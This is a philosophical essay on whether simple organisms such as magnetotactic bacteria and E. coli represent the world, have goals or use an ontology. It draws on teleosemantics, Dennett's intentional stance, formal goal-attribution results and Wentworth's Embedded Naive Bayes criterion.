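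Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, which contrasts organisms with algorithms, likewise holds that natural agency requires neither cognition nor intention. It does require that an organism make and maintain itself, and that it act in ways that suit its surroundings. Jaeger thinks the second requirement calls for predictive models, but in such a broad sense that they "need not be representational". Any process or structure that works in relation to the likely results of an action counts, and one of Jaeger's examples is a bacterium swimming up a nutrient gradient. The link between rising attractant and longer runs fits this description because it works only if conditions that have been improving will probably keep improving for another second or so.

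Adler's findings are a problem for Djedovic's view that simple agents respond directly to affordances. *E. coli* can't feed on methyl-aspartate, so a cell that swims towards it isn't responding to a real opportunity to feed. The cell might seem to be taking there to be food where there is none, which Djedovic thinks only cognitive agents can do.

The concentration of methyl-aspartate really is rising, and the cell responds correctly to that. Such molecules usually accompany food, but here they don't, and nothing in the pathway registers their link to food, rightly or wrongly. It would be simpler and more accurate to say that the cell responds directly to a chemical, and that natural selection explains why following such chemicals usually leads to food.

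## What a magnetotactic bacterium represents, and whether simple systems have beliefs, goals or an ontology

Magnetotactic bacteria, which live in ponds and seas, contain a row of tiny magnets. The Earth's magnetic field turns them like compass needles, and they swim along it towards water with little oxygen, where they do best. Philosophers have discussed them since the 1980s because they raise the same difficulty as methylation in *E. coli*. Even if something in a cell is a representation, it is hard to say what it represents. If nothing in the cell determines this, perhaps an observer does, and then it matters how much freedom the observer has.

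### How the magnet steers the cell

The magnets are crystals of an iron mineral, usually magnetite, each in its own pocket of membrane. They form a chain fixed along the cell, so when the magnetic field turns the chain, the whole cell turns with it. This turning is passive, so dead cells line up too. Living cells also swim forwards, driven by their flagella.

In most of the northern hemisphere, the Earth's magnetic field points north and slopes down into the ground, so a bacterium that swims north along it also goes down, towards the mud where oxygen runs out. In most of the southern hemisphere, the field points north but slopes upwards. Most magnetotactic bacteria there have their magnets reversed, so they swim south and down. A northern bacterium moved to the southern hemisphere keeps swimming north, which takes it up towards oxygen-rich water that can harm or kill it. Holding a bar magnet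 near the water can have the same effect on a bacterium in its home hemisphere.

Each daughter cell gets part of its parent's chain and usually inherits its magnetic direction, but a few cells end up with the opposite direction. When researchers reversed the magnetic field over samples of mud, such cells became the majority within weeks. As with RNA in a test tube, the population adapted to its conditions although no individual changed.

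Many of these bacteria also sense oxygen, which the philosophers' example leaves out. Some swim back and forth along the field and turn round when the oxygen level gets worse. The magnet only narrows their search to a line, so moving them to the other hemisphere should do them little harm. The example fits species in which the magnet also determines the direction, so that they swim one way along the field when there is too much oxygen and the other way when there is too little. In the wrong hemisphere, such a cell meets too much oxygen and keeps swimming up.

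The magnet may do more than turn the cell. *A magnetotactic bacterium capable of magnetic sensing* (2025) reports that a strain called SS-5 swims faster in a field of roughly natural strength than when researchers cancel the field. Disrupting the magnetic chain alters this difference. The strain responds to relative changes in field strength, much as *E. coli* responds to relative changes in concentration. The proposed explanation is that the field pulls on the chain, which sends a mechanical signal along the filament that holds it. If so, both the cell's orientation and something inside the cell register the field.

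### What the alignment could be about

Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, explains that a representation portrays the world as being a certain way, and so divides the possibilities into those that make it true and those that do not. One can therefore compare candidates for what the alignment represents by looking for situations in which they come apart. The table shows whether a northern bacterium is facing each of four things:

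| Situation | Along the local field | The Earth's magnetic north | Down | Oxygen-poor water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In the southern hemisphere | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| At home, with a bar magnet turning it upwards and south | Yes | No | No | No |
| At home, but with the oxygen-poor water on top | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All the candidates agree in the first row, so watching the bacterium in its home environment will never show which is right. In the other rows, whether the bacterium has made a mistake depends on which candidate one chooses.

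Many philosophers have tried to choose by asking what the alignment is for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, such theories, also called teleosemantics, make a representation's content depend at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that use it. Functions are helpful here because they allow for failure. A stopped heart, for example, still has the function of pumping blood. Most of these theories take a trait's function to be the effect for which natural selection favoured it.

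Fred Dretske, who brought the bacterium into philosophy in 1986, held that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. The magnets' function is unclear because selection favoured them for leading cells to oxygen-poor water, but they did this by following the magnetic field. If their function is to indicate oxygen-poor water, the transplanted bacterium misrepresents its surroundings. If it is only to indicate the direction of the field, the magnets are working perfectly and the bacterium is unlucky. Dretske thought nothing in such a simple organism required us to say that the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-poor water.

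Dretske then asked what would require us to say that an organism's inner state represents oxygen-poor water. Suppose an organism could detect such water by smell and temperature as well as by the magnetic field. One could still insist that its inner state represents only "this field, or this smell, or this temperature". But if the organism can also learn new signs of oxygen-poor water, no fixed list of signs is enough, and the state more plausibly represents what all the signs indicate, which is the oxygen-poor water itself. A magnetotactic bacterium can't learn in this way, so on Dretske's view it gives us no clear case of error.

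Ruth Millikan replied in 1989 that what a sign represents depends on the system that uses it, regardless of how the sign is produced. Following the magnet's pull benefits the cell only if there is oxygen-poor water in that direction, whether the pull comes from the Earth, a bar magnet or an accident. The pull therefore represents the direction of oxygen-poor water, and the transplanted bacterium misrepresents that direction.

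Millikan's answer gives a definite content, but it requires a sign and a user of the sign, which are hard to separate here. The field turns the cell, and the flagella push it in whatever direction it faces. No part of the cell uses the alignment as input. The answer will fit SS-5 better if its mechanical signal turns out to control its motors.

Tyler Burge denies that the bacterium represents anything. In his view, biological functions concern practical success, not accuracy. An animal that flees from every rustle may survive because it so often mistakes harmless sounds for predators. Burge also argues that we can fully explain the bacterium's behavior by its sensitivity to the field, the movement this produces, and how that movement helped its ancestors survive, so calling the alignment true or false explains nothing more. For Burge, representation begins with perception, in which a creature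 can distinguish the properties of things from changes in how they affect its senses. A person sees that a sheet of paper is still white when the light dims, but the bacterium has no comparable way to distinguish the pull of the field from where the oxygen is.

*Abstraction and Representation in Living Organisms*, by Horsman, Kendon and colleagues, presents a much more lenient framework, on which even bacteria can represent information in arbitrary signal molecules. But an account that accepts such molecules as representations might still exclude the magnet, because the magnet is not arbitrary in the same way. Another molecule could do the job of CheY, the protein that carries signals to the motors in *E. coli*, if the parts that make it and respond to it changed to match. But magnetite steers the cell by physical force, so a crystal that wasn't magnetic could not replace it.

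### Error without a history

If a chemist assembled an exact copy of a northern bacterium from scratch, the copy would swim down to the mud like the original, but its magnets would have no history of selection. On a theory like Millikan's, they could therefore neither represent nor misrepresent anything. Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, considers the related worry that such theories use evolution to explain something that requires an account of the organism as it is now. Some philosophers have looked for functions that do not depend on history, but Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, objects to all theories of that type.

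Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, base functions on self-maintenance. They say that the heart's function is to pump blood at a certain rate, because the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body rely on this for their upkeep. Similarly, a magnetotactic cell's metabolism relies on the cell staying where oxygen is scarce. A northern bacterium that swims upwards in the southern hemisphere goes wrong because it is leaving the conditions that the rest of the cell needs now. The newly assembled copy would go wrong in the same way.

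This supplies a norm but not a content. The bacterium needs oxygen-poor water, and in its usual surroundings it has to swim down to reach it. That its movement is bad for it doesn't tell us whether it has a false belief about oxygen, a false belief about which way is down, or no belief at all. Barandiaran and Rama mainly discuss purpose and mean their account to be compatible with different views about meaning. *Towards a deflationary biosemantics* (2026) combines Millikan's ideas with the theory of autopoiesis and argues explicitly that biological activity can have normative content without representation.

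Barandiaran and Rama also argue that behaviour is goal-directed only if the goal shapes it from the start, the system can correct for disturbances or switch to other means on the way, and what the system does afterwards depends on whether it succeeded. They reject the idea that a system's goal is simply the state in which it ends up, because then the main goal of every living thing would be to die, and nothing could fail to reach its goal.

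Barandiaran and Rama's main example is a mistake that infants make at about 8 to 12 months. An infant finds a toy in one place several times, then watches an adult hide it somewhere else, and after a few seconds reaches for the old place. They explain the mistake as a conflict between a habit and the goal of getting the toy. The failure leads infants to look at the adult more, and some then search in the right place.

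The bacterium meets these requirements much less well. The magnetic field turns the cell back on course after a jolt, but it would also realign a compass needle. In the wrong hemisphere the cell just keeps swimming upwards, which resembles what Barandiaran and Rama call blind repetition. The cell looks more goal-directed when its oxygen sensor is considered, because it reverses once it has gone far enough. But Barandiaran and Rama designed these requirements for animals with habits and nervous systems, so a cell could fail them and still have a simpler norm of its own.

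### Beliefs as a method of prediction

Another approach comes from Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. Someone taking the physical stance uses the laws of physics and the system's composition. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the system works as intended, as people do when they set an alarm clock. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in rich detail, so there is no need to look for content inside the cell.

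One can take the intentional stance towards the bacterium by saying that it wants oxygen-poor water and believes that this lies along the field. This gives the right predictions in both hemispheres, but "it swims along the field" gives the same ones with less effort. The intentional stance is more useful for a chess player, because anyone who knows the rules can predict that the player will probably try to save a threatened queen, while nobody could predict a game from the physics of the player's brain.

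Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, replace predictive success with a test of consistency. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard type of problem in which an agent has to act without seeing the full state of its world. To interpret a system as solving one, an observer must

1. assign to each internal state a probability distribution over the states of a hidden world,
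2. check that these distributions change as Bayes' theorem requires when the system receives an input, and
3. check that the system's actions are the best ones for some goal, given those probabilities.

Biehl and Virgo propose to use "agent" for the system together with such an interpretation. The hidden world and the goal can be purely mathematical and need not match the system's real surroundings, so the transplanted bacterium can keep consistent beliefs that are false. But an observer can describe the hidden world in terms of north, down or oxygen, and the test gives no basis for choosing among them. Biehl and Virgo even show that a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as acting, though its "actions" exist only in the interpretation.

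In *Representation and Agency*, Shea contrasts accounts that ground beliefs in patterns of behaviour with realist accounts, on which robust agency requires real internal representations. The behaviour-based accounts have to assume that an agent's beliefs are somewhat coherent, because otherwise the beliefs couldn't be used to predict anything. Shea argues that realists should require coherence too when they explain agency, because agents characteristically have mechanisms that keep their representations coherent. The transplanted bacterium seems to lack such a mechanism. Its magnet keeps it heading for the surface while its oxygen sensor detects still too much oxygen, and nothing in the cell uses this conflict to correct the course. So even a realist who counted the states of both the magnet and the sensor as representations would have some reason to doubt that the cell is much of an agent.

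### A goal for every behaviour

McGregor and colleagues consider only a system's responses to its inputs, not its internal states. An observer can always imagine a world and a goal for which those responses are the best possible, as the boulder example showed. In their framework, a goal is an event that may happen at any step, and the system succeeds if the event happens at least once.

Some of these readings are trivial because they assume a world where success is impossible, so all behaviours are equally good. Requiring the system's actual behaviour to be the only optimal one would exclude these readings, but every deterministic system (one whose inputs fully determine what it does) still has a reading that meets the requirement.

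The proof, which McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, set out in full, constructs a suitable world for any deterministic system:

1. At each step, the world provides a random input and a three in four chance of success.
2. It then compares the system's action with what the system would actually have done after those inputs.
3. If they match, the next step offers the same chance of success. If they do not, success is impossible from then on.

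A system that always behaves as it actually does gets a fresh chance at every step, so it is certain to succeed eventually. Any other behaviour risks running out of chances:

| First step with a different action | Chance of ever succeeding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 93.75% |
| 3 | 98.4% |
| Never | 100% |

In general, if the first different action comes at step k whatever the inputs, the chance of success is 1 − (1/4)ᵏ. Any chance between zero and one could replace three in four. Success can't be certain at any step, because the system could then do anything afterwards without lowering its chance of success, and its actual behaviour would no longer be the only best one.

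On this reading, a magnetotactic bacterium believes it will lose all hope if it ever stops responding to the field and to oxygen exactly as it does. One could say the same of a broken thermostat or a boulder. The goal adds nothing, because an observer must already know the system's whole behaviour to describe the world that rewards it. Being able to attribute beliefs and goals to a system therefore shows little about it.

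A system that behaves at random can't be uniquely optimal in this way. Its behaviour is a mixture of deterministic behaviours, and its chance of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them must do as well or better. But it can be uniquely optimal among systems with the same limitations. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about a driver who must leave a motorway at the second exit but can't remember passing any exits. Always turning off fails, and so does always driving on. A driver who turns off with probability p at each exit succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. Tossing a coin is therefore the single best policy for a driver with no memory, although it works only a quarter of the time.

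The framework also shows that an observer can't always attribute beliefs separately from goals. Suppose an agent needs to succeed only once, and its first step has a 90% chance of success. If that step succeeds, pressing button A next would bring a second success, and if it fails, pressing button B would bring the first. The agent can't tell which has happened. It should press B, because a second success adds nothing, even though A is more likely to work. It therefore acts as if it were sure the first step had failed. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always update the beliefs attributed to an optimal agent in this way, by applying Bayes' theorem and assuming that the agent has not yet succeeded, which they call value-laden filtering.

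### When a goal is worth attributing

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't say which readings are better or more natural. They suspect that the answer has to do with limited memory and other constraints. An earlier proposal, by Laurent Orseau and others in 2018, compares two types of description directly. A "device" description states what the system does in response to each input, while an "agent" description states what the system is trying to optimise. Bayes' rule then gives a probability that the system is an agent, based on its behaviour:

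odds of agent to device = prior odds × (probability of the behaviour if agent / probability if device)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on the paths of an object in a small simulated grid. Their method needs a set of possible devices, a set of possible agents and a prior probability for each. Suppose we measure the length of each description in bits and halve its prior probability for every extra bit. "Swim along the field until oxygen is low" might take 20 bits. A description that gives the bacterium a goal, a belief about where oxygen-poor water lies and a rule for acting on both might take 35. If both predict the behaviour equally well, the device description is 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, times more probable. For an animal that reaches its nest from hundreds of starting points by whichever paths are open, a list of all its responses might take 500 bits, while a goal and a map might take 200.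 The agent description is then overwhelmingly more probable.

This restores some of the difference that the construction removed. A goal is worth attributing when it is a shorter way of stating what the system does. The world that penalises every departure has to contain a full description of the system's actual behaviour to check each action, so that reading is longer than the device description and can never do better than it.

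But McGregor and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues have to assume well-defined classes of agents and non-agents at the outset. For any deterministic behaviour, some goal fits perfectly, so any preference for the device description must come from the prior. The description lengths also depend on the language used. In a language with a short word for "oxygen-poor water" and none for "field", the bacterium might be classified as an agent.

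Simplicity has another weakness, which Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann pointed out in 2018. "The bacterium wants oxygen-poor water and does what will get it there" is hardly simpler than "the bacterium wants oxygen-rich water and always does the opposite of what will get it there", and both predict the same movements. We prefer the first because we assume that organisms are at least roughly competent at meeting their needs. That assumption is reasonable for a product of natural selection, but we can't infer it from the movements alone.

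Predictive gain, Dennett's favoured test, depends on who is predicting. A being that could track every molecule of a chess player could predict the player's moves without mentioning beliefs. Dennett replied that it would still miss a real pattern that many physically different games share. For a magnetotactic bacterium, though, even people with ordinary abilities predict almost no better by mentioning beliefs.

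### Whether agency depends on a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that an observer must always make some arbitrary choices before deciding whether a system is an agent. They start from the conditions of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, but divide normativity into having a goal and adapting one's behaviour to it. Each of the resulting four conditions calls for a choice:

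| Condition | What the observer must choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Where the system ends | A stick can belong to the person using it or to the surroundings |
| Source of action | Which variables to include in a causal model | A system can count as an agent in one model and not in another |
| Goal | What makes a goal meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal |
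| Adaptivity | Which changes count as adapting | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule itself never changes |

Abel and colleagues call a full set of such choices a reference frame, by analogy with physics. The second row draws on Kenton and colleagues, who acknowledge that their test for agents depends on the choice of variables. For the third row, Abel and colleagues also cite a result about inferring goals from behaviour. A goal that assigns zero value to every outcome makes everything a system does optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour.

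Their argument is informal, and they leave a proof and an exact definition of a frame to later work. They are right that inputs and outputs alone do not determine whether a system has a goal, as the construction above shows. But it doesn't follow that all frames are equally good, or that everything depends on the frame. In physics, although a train's speed depends on the frame, braking throws the passengers forward in every frame. Similarly, whichever frame we choose, a magnetotactic cell that goes without energy for long enough will fall apart, while a chain of magnetite crystals in a dish will not.

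Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde base individuality and norms on facts of this kind, which an input-output description leaves out. An observer still has to decide that self-maintenance is the right basis for a norm, but can't then choose which systems maintain themselves or what would destroy them. The observer has more freedom in attributing beliefs, because the cell's dependence on oxygen-poor water doesn't determine whether its magnet is about oxygen.

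### Whether *E. coli* has a single ontology

In agent foundations, a system's ontology is the set of things and distinctions it uses to model its world. In 2019 John Wentworth proposed working out the wants and ontology of *E. coli* as a step towards doing the same for humans, which Wentworth regards as the core of making AI do what people want. The plan was to take a real system that looks like an agent, apply the best available theory of agents to it, and revise the theory wherever it failed.

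Wentworth had already tried this with financial markets. Standard theorems suggest that a market which offers no sure profits should act as if it were maximising a single measure of value, but markets turned out not to have such a measure in general. Wentworth concluded that a committee of several agents was a better description. *E. coli* might similarly lack a single set of wants.

One reader objected that *E. coli* has no single set of wants or single ontology. We attribute wants and a model of the world to the bacterium because doing so is a convenient way to think about something complicated. Different attributions have different advantages, and none may be clearly best. The reader added that describing something as an agent loses a good deal of accuracy. For example, knowing what a person wants barely helps predict the exact words they will write.

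Wentworth replied that whether a system uses a particular probabilistic model of the world is an objective fact, even when the system follows the model only approximately. Wentworth also expected there to be much less choice of description than there seems to be, because some ways of simplifying a system are natural. In Wentworth's example, physicists describe the flow of a fluid by ignoring the motion of individual molecules and tracking the average density and momentum in each small region. These averages are enough to predict the same averages a moment later. If further statistics about the molecules' speeds are added, predicting those may require still more statistics, and if the averages for some regions are dropped, the predictions for the others fail.

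The reader was not convinced that this would leave only one description of an agent. A model of a person may also predict surprisingly well what the person and their phone do together, or what something slightly larger or smaller does. Picking the model that predicts best for its size would be simple, but the reader thought it would be wrong. Wentworth expected humans to have a natural description as agents with wants, with few others close to it.

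The fluid example shows that one simplification can be better than similar ones for reasons independent of an observer's taste. It is less clear that this helps settle whether a system has wants. The chemistry of *E. coli* has a similar natural simplification, in which the attractant, the methylation level and the activity of CheA are enough to predict how the last two will change. But these are chemical quantities, not wants, so a description can be natural without describing the system as an agent.

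McGregor and colleagues note that a person can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, although both beliefs are true in exactly the same situations. Their framework can't distinguish such beliefs. If an ontology includes the terms in which a system divides up the world, behaviour alone won't reveal it, so identifying it also requires examining how the system works.

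### A test for one kind of world-model

Wentworth's claim about objective world-models rests on a criterion called Embedded Naive Bayes. Naive Bayes is a simple way to combine evidence about something hidden, such as whether there is an earthquake. It assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once one knows whether the hidden thing is present. The logarithm of the odds is then the sum of one term for the starting odds and one for each piece of evidence.

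A seismologist with no training in statistics might give every sensor one score for when it goes off and another for when it doesn't, then add up the scores. The total behaves like the log odds of an earthquake, so the seismologist is using a Naive Bayes model without knowing it. If the scores are badly chosen, the model is wrong, but the seismologist is still using it.

To apply this to any system, let x₁, x₂ and so on be its inputs and f(x) the state that it computes from them. If the hidden thing is either present or absent, the system embeds a Naive Bayes model when there are functions G, g₁, g₂ and so on, and a constant c, such that for all inputs

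G(f(x)) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + …

G converts the system's state into log odds, c is the starting odds, and each g is the weight of one piece of evidence. The hidden thing doesn't appear in the equation, because it is only a hypothesis about what the system is modelling.

Take an imaginary cell with two receptors for two different chemicals. Each receptor is either bound or free, and the cell's state is the number of bound receptors. The equation has solutions in which both receptors carry equal weight. Here are three of them, all with even starting odds:

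| Bound receptors | Probability of food if each receptor is right 3 times in 4 | Probability of food if each is right 9 times in 10 | Probability of poison if each is right 3 times in 4, and binding is a sign of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.2% | 90% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 98.8% | 10% |

So the cell passes, and an observer can say that it treats the two chemicals as separate and equally strong signs of one hidden thing. But the equation doesn't determine how strong those signs are, or whether the hidden thing is food, poison or something else.

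A different cell might have one state when exactly one receptor is bound and another state otherwise. If a and b are the changes in log odds when the first and second receptors bind, then a + b must be zero, because having both bound gives the same state as having neither. Also, a must equal b, because having only the first bound gives the same state as having only the second. Both are therefore zero, so binding gives the cell no information about the hidden thing. This cell doesn't embed a Naive Bayes model in any useful sense.

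Strictly, it still satisfies the equation, because constants solve it for every system. When a reader pointed this out, Wentworth agreed that the criterion needs another assumption. The simplest is that G and the other functions are monotonic, meaning they never switch between rising and falling, but Wentworth was not yet convinced that this was the right one.

Whether a cell has a Naive Bayes model can depend on what is assumed about G. For example, two chemicals might be poisonous separately but nourishing together, and a cell's state might be −1 with one of them, 0 with neither and +1 with both. If each binding changes the log odds by the same amount a, the equation holds with G(−1) = c + a, G(0) = c and G(+1) = c + 2a. In this model, each chemical is a sign of the same hidden thing, even though the cell reacts in opposite ways to one chemical and to both. But as the state goes from −1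 to 0 to +1, G either falls and then rises or rises and then falls, so if G must be monotonic, the cell has no Naive Bayes model. The cell is the same under either assumption, so the criterion will be fully objective only when there is a good reason for choosing one assumption over another.

At a fixed level of methylation, real *E. coli* probably passes the test. In a widely used model of its receptors, different attractants make separate contributions that add up before they affect CheA. Experiments on the cell could have shown otherwise, so Wentworth is right that not everything is up to the observer. The magnetotactic bacterium's alignment also passes, but the result is uninformative because alignment depends on a single input, the direction of the field, and with one input there is always a solution in which g₁ matches G. The hidden thing could then be the direction of magnetic north,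 of the mud or of oxygen-poor water.
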